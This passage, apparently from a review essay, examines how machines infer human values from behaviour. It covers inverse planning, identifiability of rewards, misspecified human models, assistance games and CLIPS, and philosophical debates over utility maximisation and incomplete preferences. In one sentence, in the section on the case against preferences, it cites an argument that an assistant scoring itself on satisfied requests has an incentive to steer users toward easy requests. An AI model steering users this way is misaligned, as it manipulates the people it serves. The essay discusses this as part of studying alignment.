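| Behaviour as code | About 20 steps, plus a trained language model | Slow to write the programs, fast to run them | Good for routines, weaker for goals | High, but the purpose may be missing |
| Two-stage decision rules | Many choices by the same person | Fast after fitting | Only to options with the same features | High, but not yet tested with users |
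| Instance-based learning | 500 episodes in the main test | Slower as memories accumulate | Weak when the preferred object is far away | Memories are readable, values only implied |
| Values as learned concepts | A map of a person's concepts and feelings, which nobody has yet built | Unknown | Broad in theory, but untested | Unknown |

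## Checking the inferred values and acting on them

If an inverse planning model's inferences match those of people who watched the student walk to the far truck, that is evidence about how observers think. The model may still be wrong about his taste in food, because the observers could have made the same mistake. To check a claim about the student himself, we need a case where the right answer is available, such as a simulated student whose tastes the researchers chose, a choice that the model predicted in advance, or the student's own account of what he wanted.

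How much this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that a machine that is learning to imitate an expert can use a reward function that misdescribes what the expert wants, as long as it helps the imitation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, which learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. The system's suggestions could be good even if it were wrong about why drivers avoid a hill. A machine meant to serve someone's preferences in new circumstances also has to get the reasons right.

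### Different values, same behaviour

Suppose Mexican food is worth u more to the student than Korean food and the walk to the Mexican truck costs him c. The softmax rule gives

P(walks on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u − c))).

Only the product β × (u − c) affects what he does, so these three students are equally likely to walk on:

| β | Extra value of Mexican food (u) | Cost of the walk (c) | β × (u − c) | Chance of walking on |
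|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0.73 |
| −1 | −4 | −3 | 1 | 0.73 |

The second row doubles the utilities and halves β, which is mostly harmless because it describes the same preferences in different units. Skalse and Abate report a proof that a softmax model with the wrong β still infers a reward function that correctly ranks every possible way of behaving. A wrong β does matter if something else fixes the scale of the utilities. If we knew that the walk lowered his utility by 3, assuming β = 0.5 would imply that Mexican food was worth 5 more to him, and β = 2 would imply 3.5.

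The third row reverses both signs. This student prefers Korean food, enjoys walking, and usually picks the option he likes less. Changing the length of the walk wouldn't distinguish him from a student with the opposite preferences who usually picks the option he likes more, because the two minus signs cancel at every distance. Nearly everyone would dismiss this explanation, but only by assuming that people mostly choose what they like.

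The noise can also be interpreted in more than one way. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same softmax formula by assuming that a person always takes the best option, but that the observer can't see everything that affects the choice. On this interpretation, the student who stops at the Korean truck hasn't made a mistake, and he may have noticed a long queue at the other truck. An assistant should correct a mistake but respect a choice made for a good reason that it can't see, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

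### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When two explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't solve the problem. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, and suppose that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Several absurd pairs then fit perfectly:

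- The person maximises immediate reward, and gets a reward of 1 for whatever he in fact does.
- He minimises immediate reward, and gets −1 for whatever he does.
- He values nothing, and his planner would produce the same behaviour for any reward function.

The complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner of any pair that fits on its reward function gives the person's behaviour, so a few extra lines turn a program for the pair into a program for the behaviour. A few more lines turn the behaviour into any of the absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of a sensible planner and its reward function takes only two minus signs, so a person's real values and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

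Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A sensible account has to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and sometimes within one person. The rest of their argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that encodes the right answer as a single character.

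The result is limited, because a program for an absurd pair can contain the sensible planner and reward function as a step in its calculation. Simplicity might therefore lead us to a program that contains the right pair but not tell us which part of it to call "what he wants". That is still a serious problem for an assistant. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that if any reward function is possible, then whatever the assistant does, there is one under which it does at least half as badly as it possibly could.

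### What else could settle it

People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A model can include such assumptions, as the softmax planner does when it requires β to be positive. This works well for inferring what someone wants for lunch, but less well where human observers disagree. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

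Another reply is that we can ask the student. If he says he loves Mexican food, the third row of the table looks even less plausible. But speaking is also behaviour, and a person who reliably chose the wrong lunch might just as reliably say the wrong thing. So we have to assume that people usually mean what they say. This is reasonable, though Mindermann and Armstrong note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

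*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an essay presenting the argument in plainer language, describes a machine that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses a different button. In the essay's three interpretations, the switch forces the machine to act against its wishes, frees it to follow them, or changes what it enjoys. One commenter replies that there may be no correct interpretation for a machine that doesn't choose by predicting rewards. The same might be true of some human habits.

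Another commenter suggests watching people learn. A small child might first choose a cricket over a cupcake and cry, but by the fiftieth time reliably take the cupcake and smile. To infer that the child prefers cupcakes, we need only assume that people get better at obtaining what they want, which is weaker than assuming that they choose well now. The weaker assumption could still be wrong, since a perverse learner would get steadily better at obtaining what it disliked.

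Varied situations solve a different part of the problem, such as the ambiguity between saving time and saving fuel for the simulated drivers in Shanghai. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites recent proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove this ambiguity. The paper's method first tries every available environment in turn, then picks whichever should reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward function that transferred equally well.

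These results assume that the model of choice is right. The student with both signs reversed would behave like the ordinary one in all the environments, so observing behaviour in varied situations can't rule him out. Once we assume that people tend to choose what they prefer, such observations can resolve much of the remaining uncertainty about what they value.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

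No planner describes people exactly, so it matters whether a small error in the planner leads to a small error in the inferred values. Some errors are clearly harmful. In one example from *Human irrationality*, a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for her to consider. Under the softmax model, her choice implies that the distant reward can't be much better.

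The model can also be wrong about a person's options or information. A shopper might buy the product with flashy packaging because she had no way to judge the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that in the most extreme cases, a mistake about the options leads the robot towards the opposite of the true reward function. Some of these mistakes do much less harm than others, so designers may be able to err in the safer direction.

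Medical records raise a similar difficulty. If a doctor withholds a drug because the patient looks frail, but the record doesn't mention frailty, the decision looks like a mistake or a strange preference. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. These changes can suggest where information might be missing, but they can't establish that the doctor had it.

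Two groups have studied the general question mathematically and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first prove a pessimistic result. When actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small difference between a person and the assumed model can cause an error in the inferred reward of more than half the maximum. But the proof relies on a very contrived person, whose choices are odd at exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

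Their main result is more hopeful:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of choice.

The error in the model of choice is a standard measure of how far the person's real choice probabilities differ from the assumed ones in the situations she encounters. The number c depends on how sharply choices change with the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. This holds only if the choice probabilities have a certain smooth shape (strong log-concavity). Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

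They also tested the idea on a game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played, and often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' pooled behaviour, then treated the program as the true human. They started with a model that assumed near-perfect play and gradually mixed in the imitation. As the model became more human-like, the estimate of the reward improved, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate. The test was fairly easy, because the only unknown in the reward function was the horizontal position of the landing pad.

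Skalse and Abate are much less optimistic. They prove that if a model's discount factor (the multiplier for each step of delay) is even slightly wrong, the reward function it infers can be far from the true one. Suppose a reward function gives 990 for entering a room and −1,000 for leaving it on the next step. With a factor of 0.99, a visit is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so a model that assumes this factor can include these two rewards without changing its predictions. But if the person's real factor is 0.98, these rewards make a visit worth 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10. If a cup of tea is worth 1 to her, the inferred reward function could imply that a pointless visit to the room is ten times as good as the tea.

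A small enough mistake about how actions affect the world, or a small error in measuring behaviour, has the same consequence. If walking on is better by 0.01 for one student and worse by 0.01 for another, the first walks on 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75% (with β = 1). With a slight error in counting, we would mistake one student for the other.

The conclusions differ partly because the two groups measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the numbers in the two reward functions, so they would regard these students as almost identical. Skalse and Abate would regard them as opposites, because they ignore the overall size of the numbers and compare how the reward functions rank behaviour. They object that a small numerical distance can hide a complete reversal of preferences. It can, but neither student here would lose much if an assistant confused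 them. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge that their proof about small errors in behaviour demonstrates a problem only near complete indifference.

The discount-factor result is harder to dismiss, because researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. But it concerns what a model can guarantee, and its example uses two huge, cancelling rewards that few people would expect anyone to have. A prior that favoured small rewards would make them less probable. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function.

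The newest guarantee, from Villin and colleagues, lies between the two positions. They extend their results to people who don't fit the assumed model of choice, with an extra error proportional to how far the person's behaviour falls short of optimal. That error is small for a skilled driver but larger for the smoker who wants to quit. The guarantee also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features that the researchers already know.

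More data won't necessarily reveal that the assumed model of choice is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors in estimating behaviour from errors in that model. If the model is wrong, the method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's.

### A checking procedure

Suppose the student values Mexican food at 6 more than Korean food, with β = 1, but fails to notice the far truck half the time. Our model assumes that he always notices it. Five checks, in this order, would help to reveal the problem:

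1. **Recover known values from simulated people.** We first simulate a student who fits the model and confirm that it infers 6. Then we simulate students who don't fit it. When the walk costs 3, the inattentive student walks on 48% of the time, and the model infers that Mexican food is worth only 2.9 more to him. The size of this error shows how much the assumption matters. *MAVRL* (2026) describes a severe test of this type, in which simulated people choose with a β of 0.1 while the model assumes 10.
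2. **Predict choices that the model hasn't seen.** These should include new kinds of situation. On further walks of the same length, the wrong model would predict his behaviour perfectly. If the truck were only 1 unit away, it would predict that he walks on 87% of the time, when he would really do so about 50% of the time.
3. **Remove components one at a time.** Suppose we add a chance of not noticing the truck, and the model now predicts both the long and the short walks. If taking this component out again makes the predictions worse, the data support it. If nothing changes, the data give no reason to include it, though it might still matter somewhere else.
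4. **Vary the prior.** *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) gave an observer the wrong idea of a simulated learner's initial uncertainty. The observer's errors were largest early on and generally shrank as observations accumulated. If the prior still affects the answer after a great deal of data, we should suspect an identifiability problem. A student with both signs reversed who starts with a probability of 1% against an otherwise identical ordinary student will still have 1% after a thousand walks.
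5. **Ask the person.** The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) puts the preferences it has inferred into words, so that people can correct them, and concentrates on features that their demonstrations left unclear. The student could simply tell us that he hadn't seen the truck.

A model with both signs reversed could pass the first four checks. Only the last check gives new evidence against such a model, and only if we assume the student means what he says.

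### Helping when the goal is uncertain

Even a well-tested model usually leaves several goals possible. Acting on the most probable one ignores how bad a wrong guess would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) proposed treating the situation as a cooperative game, now called an assistance game. The person and the assistant share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant therefore has a reason to learn from what the person does, and the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal the goal.

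Suppose a robot is fetching the student's lunch and gives a 70% probability to his wanting Mexican food and 30% to Korean. The right lunch is worth 10 to him and the wrong one 2. Interrupting him to ask costs 1. Then

bring Mexican food now: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

ask first: 10 − 1 = 9.

The robot should ask unless it is more than 87.5% confident. At that confidence, guessing is worth 0.875 × 10 + 0.125 × 2 = 9, the same as asking. If he gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 = 8.2. That is still better than guessing at 70% confidence, but the robot should now go ahead without asking once it is more than 77.5% confident.

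This calculation is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the robot's planner is wrong, so the robot gives Mexican food a probability of 95% when the evidence supports only 70%. It will expect 9.6 from acting immediately and won't ask, although asking would be worth 1.4 more on average. Overconfidence can therefore stop the robot from asking a question that would have exposed the mistake.

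Solving an assistance game exactly is usually impractical, and the solution may assume more strategic skill than people have. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, simplify it by giving the assistant a fixed model of the person. Their system, CLIPS, assumes that she makes a joint plan for both of them, follows her part with some softmax noise, and may say aloud a short summary of what she has planned. It then combines her actions with her words:

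P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan).

A language model estimates how likely she is to use those words for a given part of the plan. If she puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", CLIPS can infer that she wants three of each. CLIPS must leave its own actions out of the calculation. If it has stood still so far and treats this as part of her plan, it will conclude that she chose a goal she needs no help with.

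CLIPS then takes whichever action has the lowest expected cost, given its uncertainty about her goal. In one puzzle, she asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so CLIPS opens that one without having to decide which gem she wants. But when choosing an action, CLIPS ignores what the action might reveal about her goal, and it can't ask questions, so it could not choose the better option in the lunch example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this for future work.

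CLIPS was tested on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems and the assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors. A hundred participants also judged the person's goal and chose how to help, each seeing 15 puzzles. The table separates accuracy from agreement with participants. "Correct help" is the share of chosen actions that were among the best available.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Correct help | Correlation with people's goal judgements |
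|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | 0.10 |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – |

Guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so actions alone were almost useless here. Words alone were much more useful, and adding actions still helped considerably. Plans took 26% longer with words only and 68% longer with actions only. In 25 tasks in a simulated household, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for words only and 0.25 for actions only.

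CLIPS chose the right help more often than the average participant did. Its choices also correlated at 0.96 with the participants' average choices, because averaging removes many individual mistakes.

The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable. The researchers also gave GPT-4V only the final frame of each animation and no worked examples. A more important limitation is that the person being helped was simulated and followed a joint plan of the kind that CLIPS assumes. Real people ask for the wrong key, change their minds or forget that a door is locked, and the experiment doesn't measure how much CLIPS would help them.

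## How these models compare with utility maximisation

Most inverse planning models assume an agent that maximises utility with some noise. The models of the student at the food trucks and the pair with the burrito both use a softmax choice rule, which approaches strict maximisation as β rises. Because the two approaches overlap, it is more useful to ask which assumptions of utility maximisation each model changes than to treat them as rivals.

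Some models change the planner. Alice, for example, discounts the future hyperbolically, and the agents in SIPS search only part of the way to a goal. Other models change what the utility function covers. Dana's, for example, includes strangers' welfare. Very few models drop utility altogether, as ROTE does with its scripts. The two-stage model of kidney decisions has no planner, but it still gives every patient a score.

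The softmax noise is also an assumption. Suppose the student likes Korean and Mexican food equally and both trucks are beside him, so he chooses each half the time. If a second, identical Mexican truck parks next to the first, softmax gives each truck a probability of one third, so the probability that he chooses Korean food falls from 50% to 33%. Most people would expect it to stay at about 50%.

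There are three separate claims to assess: that people maximise utility, that observers assume they do, and that a machine should maximise the utility it infers.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that gives the claim about people a precise meaning. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out its four conditions, or axioms:

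- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes coffee at least as much as tea, and tea at least as much as water, she likes coffee at least as much as water.
- Continuity: if she ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, there is some gamble between coffee and water that she likes exactly as much as tea.
- Independence: if she likes tea at least as much as water, she likes a coin flip between tea and juice at least as much as a coin flip between water and juice. The same holds for any other probability and any other drink in place of juice.

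If her preferences satisfy all four conditions, and only then, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as she does. The proof also suggests a way to measure her utilities. Suppose we set coffee at 10 and water at 0, and she is indifferent between tea and a machine that delivers coffee 60% of the time and water otherwise. Tea must then have a utility of 6. The scale is arbitrary, so utilities of 25 for coffee, 17 for tea and 5 for water would describe her preferences equally well.

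The theorem shows that anyone who satisfies the axioms has preferences that look as if they came from calculating utilities. It doesn't show that people actually calculate utilities, or that anybody satisfies the axioms. On this reading, utilities summarise a person's preferences, so it would be circular to say that she prefers coffee because it has a higher utility. Inverse planning models instead treat utilities as part of what produces her choices. That may be a good theory of choice, but it needs separate evidence.

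Some of the evidence is against it. Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in the 1950s that many people make in a way no utility function over money can match. In this version, one of 100 tickets wins:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A, because B is certain, but prefer C to D. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring B to A requires

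0.34 × utility of $2,400 > 0.33 × utility of $2,500,

and preferring C to D requires the opposite. The two choices differ only in the prize for tickets 35–100, which is the same for both lotteries in each pair, so the independence axiom says to ignore it.

Adding noise doesn't solve the problem. The difference in expected utility between B and A is exactly the same as between D and C, so a softmax chooser is as likely to take B over A as D over C, whatever her utilities and β. If a population of such choosers mostly takes B, it must also mostly take D.

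### Two careers, neither better

Completeness fails in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Suppose Nadia has offers for both and thinks neither is better. If the jobs were equally good, each with a utility of 50, a slightly higher offer from the law firm would raise that job's utility to 51, and she should take it. But when the firm raises its offer, she finds the choice just as hard as before.

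No other utilities would fit her preferences. If law and music have the same utility, any improvement to law must give it the higher utility, and if they have different utilities, she should have preferred one from the start. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and call options like these incommensurable.

Softmax choice doesn't fit someone who reliably takes extra money when the jobs are otherwise the same, but remains torn between law and music after a small pay rise in law. Suppose Nadia would take the better-paid law job over the original one 99% of the time. If the original law job and the music job have equal utility, softmax choice implies that she would also take the better-paid law job over the music job 99% of the time, whatever β is. A defender of softmax choice therefore can't explain such indecision by saying that the rise is too small to change her choices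 noticeably.

One alternative to a single utility score is to score each value separately. Law might score 8 for pay and 3 for artistic satisfaction, the better-paid law job 9 and 3, and music 3 and 8. Nadia prefers an option only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. She therefore prefers the better-paid law job to the original, but has no preference between either law job and music. This rule is too cautious by itself, because it would leave her undecided even if law paid a hundred times as much. A model could leave fewer choices undecided by considering a range of reasonable weights for the two scores and counting one option as better only if its weighted total is higher under all of them.

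Not everyone accepts that Nadia's options are incommensurable. Perhaps one career is better for her and she doesn't know which. Perhaps "better" is vague, like "bald", and this is a borderline case. Ruth Chang argues that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If Nadia merely lacks information, a month in each job might settle the matter, but if the careers are incommensurable it might not.

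Economists who define preference as choice can say that completeness holds automatically, since a person always has to do something. But on that definition, if someone chooses law over another career, her choice shows only that she chose law. An observer who infers that she values it more is making a further assumption.

It is less clear how common such gaps are. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow. Carelessness can also make choices inconsistent, so the best evidence of a gap would be a pattern like Nadia's, where the same person chooses reliably between one pair of options but is unmoved by the same improvement in another pair.

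### What observers assume

The experiments with puppets and food trucks support a modest version of the claim about observers, namely that they expect an agent to weigh rewards against costs, given the agent's beliefs. Observers don't expect perfect planning, since they can also make sense of failed plans and of lapses like Alice's.

These experiments rarely show whether observers assume that people maximise expected utility or just expect them to act sensibly. Allais's lotteries could test this. Suppose we tell observers that a stranger chose B, the certain $2,400, over A, and ask whether she will choose C or D. Observers who assume that she maximises expected utility over money should predict D. If most predict C, they are using some other theory of how people choose, or imagining what they would do themselves.

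Nadia's case suggests a similar test. Researchers could tell observers that she is torn between law and music, then ask whether they expect a small pay rise to decide her choice. If they don't, a model of how people interpret one another, such as the naive utility calculus, would have to allow observers to attribute incomplete preferences to others.

### The case against preferences

The fullest criticism of utility in this area is by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Its first author also led the work on SIPS and CLIPS, so this is partly a criticism from within. The paper describes four theses as "preferentist":

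1. People's behaviour is well modelled as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agency means maximising expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

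Few people defend all four as a package, but most approaches to AI alignment assume at least two.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the thesis about behaviour, arguing that preferences lose the meaning of the values behind them. A preference only orders two options. Values such as beauty, humour and health are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Suppose a reviewer prefers one research paper to another because it is more novel. To predict what she will think of a third paper, a model has to work out how that paper relates to existing knowledge in the field. A record of her preferences doesn't contain this information.

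The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. Nadia would first judge the two jobs separately on pay, artistry and whatever else she cares about. She would then trade these judgements off where she is willing to, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she would act on the resulting ranking, even if it is incomplete. An observer could in principle reason backwards through all three stages, but her choices might reveal little about what she means by artistry. The paper therefore suggests that language models could supply approximate meanings. It reports no experiment on this framework.

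The objection is strong against utility functions built on a few measurable features, such as time and fuel, but weaker against utility in general. A program that judged novelty well could add its judgement to an ordinary weighted sum, much as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn what professionalism means before giving it a weight. However, a weighted sum can't leave Nadia's careers unranked.

The argument against the thesis about rational agency is that a rational agent can leave options unranked. Its success depends on whether others could exploit such an agent, which the next part discusses.

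Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against matching one person's preferences, because preferences change over time and differ between settings, so it is unclear which ones an assistant should satisfy. An assistant that scores itself on satisfying requests across many settings also has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. They would instead hold it to the standard of a good assistant, which admits uncertainty about what the user wants, respects the values behind a request and doesn't harm other people. It would help Nadia find out what each career involves but leave the choice to her.

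They don't object to learned rewards for narrow tasks. Someone buying groceries is usually happy to trade quality against cost, and a single score can represent that well. They also point out that the human ratings used to train language models mostly concern whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. A rater who marks an answer as harmful is applying a standard rather than reporting what she would like for herself.

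Combining many people's preferences raises a further problem. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a system that generates copyrighted stories. Adding up their enjoyment would favour building it, even though the writers might reasonably object. The paper argues that AI systems should instead follow norms that suit their roles and that the people affected negotiate or would agree to. A driverless car, for example, would follow the rules of the road. This approach is close to resource-rational contractualism.

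*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of thick values further. As Li describes the argument, a system aligned with thin values may adopt norms that come from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. The smoker who wants to quit is a simple example of this risk.

### The case for utility, and the replies

Expected utility theory is still the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Its best-known defence is that anyone who breaks its axioms can be exploited. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean charges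 $20 for each swap to a contract the academic prefers. After three swaps, the academic is back on the original contract and $60 poorer.

Nadia's preferences aren't cyclic, but she may be exploitable too. Suppose she has the law offer and someone proposes swapping it for the music one. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. She may then agree to swap music for the same law job at $1,000 less a year, because she has no preference between those either. She would then be worse off than if she had refused both swaps.

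Drawing on work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can protect herself by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the better law job, she would refuse the worse one. She can do this without deciding whether law is better than music.

Gustafsson replies that the second swap can't be irrational, because the original law job is gone by then and only the options still open should matter. But the two swaps together are clearly irrational, and he argues that a series of choices can't be irrational unless one of them is. The mistake must therefore be the first swap, and Nadia should refuse it even though she doesn't prefer law to music. This is a step in his argument that rationality requires complete preferences. He grants that the scheme may fail in practice, because she might refuse the second swap.

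The disagreement is over whether her past choices can give her a reason now. This is plausible for careers, since doing well in one takes commitment, and a musician who keeps reconsidering law may succeed at neither. It is less plausible for someone trading contracts she has no attachment to. John Broome replies differently, arguing that ending up worse off is not puzzling if she has repudiated her earlier choice.

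The protective rule also makes Nadia's preferences harder to infer. If she swaps law for music and then refuses the worse law job, her choices are what we would expect from someone who preferred music all along. A utility function can describe what she did, but it would wrongly imply that she had a reason to leave law.

Even if Gustafsson is right about what Nadia's preferences ought to be like, his argument is no evidence that she has such preferences. It matters more for designing machines, because designers can choose whether to give a machine complete preferences.

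**Utility over whole histories.** A second defence is that utility functions are more flexible than critics allow, because they can score entire histories instead of single states. They can therefore value keeping a promise, or having a scone after tea. They can also accommodate Allais's choices. Preferring both B and C is consistent if winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a worse outcome than winning nothing when no certain prize was on offer.

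The reply is that a function this flexible can fit any behaviour, so without restrictions, "people maximise utility" rules nothing out. Even an agent that never does anything maximises some utility function. The flexibility also makes the identifiability problem worse. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she might like apples better, or she might have a utility function that gives 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. An inverse planning model can make predictions because its designers have restricted the possible utilities, for instance to a few features or to short programs. The extra flexibility doesn't help with Nadia either, since any two histories must still have either equal or unequal scores.

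**Tractability.** Utility functions are also compact. Listing preferences between every pair of 1,000 outcomes would take 499,500 entries, whereas a utility function needs 1,000 numbers, or only a few if it scores outcomes by their features. The list also couldn't rank a new outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this point and say that any replacement must be compact too.

However, a utility function that is easy to write down can still be very hard to maximise. Someone who wants the shortest route for 20 errands has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders to choose from. Some methods avoid checking every order, but nobody does such a calculation before setting out. Exact maximisation is therefore an implausible account of how people make many everyday choices, and it is sometimes impractical for machines.

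A designer could argue that values conflict and the system has to act, so whatever it does favours one value over another, and it is better to make that trade-off explicit and consistent. This is the defence of utility maximisation I find hardest to answer. A theorem by John Harsanyi extends the argument to groups. If every person and the machine satisfy the axioms of expected utility, they all share the same beliefs, and the machine prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

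Critics can reply that Harsanyi's theorem assumes that preferences are complete, which is the point in dispute. The theorem also doesn't set the weights on each person's utility, and choosing them means deciding how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. For a single person, Amartya Sen's rule permits any option that isn't worse than another available one, so Nadia may reasonably take either job, and an assistant can often ask her instead of making the trade-off itself.

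But preferences with gaps need extra rules where a utility function needs none, as a puzzle from Caspar Hare shows. Suppose a coin flip decides Nadia's career, and she can choose between two arrangements. Under one, heads means law and tails means music, with a small bonus either way. Under the other, heads means music and tails means law, with no bonus. The first looks obviously better, since it offers the same chance of each career and more money. Yet however the coin lands, the career she would get with the bonus is no better for her than the one she would get without it. Hare argues that she should take the bonus. Expected utility gives that answer immediately, while a theory that allows gaps has to add a principle to reach it.

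### Resource rationality

Resource rationality keeps the idea that people pursue what they value but counts thinking as a cost. A person chooses the way of deciding that has the highest value of

expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of reaching it.

Suppose the colleague who buys a coffee at nine every morning would lose 2 units of utility in time and effort by comparing all the nearby cafés, and would on average find a coffee worth 0.5 units more. A visitor in town for one day should go to the first café she sees. Someone starting a permanent job should compare the cafés once and then go to the best one out of habit, because the better coffee makes up for the effort after four days. The theory therefore predicts both that people form habits and when they form them.

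Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work that explains several apparent errors, including habits and the tendency to overestimate extreme events, as efficient uses of limited thought. This approach has an advantage over adding biases to a planner one at a time, where researchers may leave out an important one. SIPS applies the same idea by limiting how much its agents can search. A model that accounts for limited thought can also treat a decision someone considered for a week as better evidence of her values than one she made in a second.

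The paper suggests that resource rationality may also help to rule out the student who reliably chooses what he dislikes, since choosing this way would be a poor use of any amount of thought. But resource rationality rules him out only by assumption, just as requiring β to be positive does.

We can adjust assumptions about mental effort to fit behaviour as easily as we can adjust utilities. Unless we measure the effort separately, we could explain the smoker's relapse, or any other lapse, by the effort of resisting. One way to measure it would be to put people under time pressure and check whether their errors increase as the model predicts. Most resource-rational models also use a single utility scale, so they explain why Nadia might stop deliberating but not why a pay rise leaves her undecided.

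### How alignment research defines values

Researchers commonly assume that a machine should maximise inferred utility, though they often don't say so. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Only 9% based values on principles, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

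These figures are weak evidence about inverse planning in psychology because of how the papers were sampled. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, mostly about training AI systems on human feedback, and selected from the most cited papers between 2016 and 2024 that cited those four. Training on human feedback normally involves maximising a learned reward, so a high figure for utility maximisation was almost guaranteed, as the team acknowledges.

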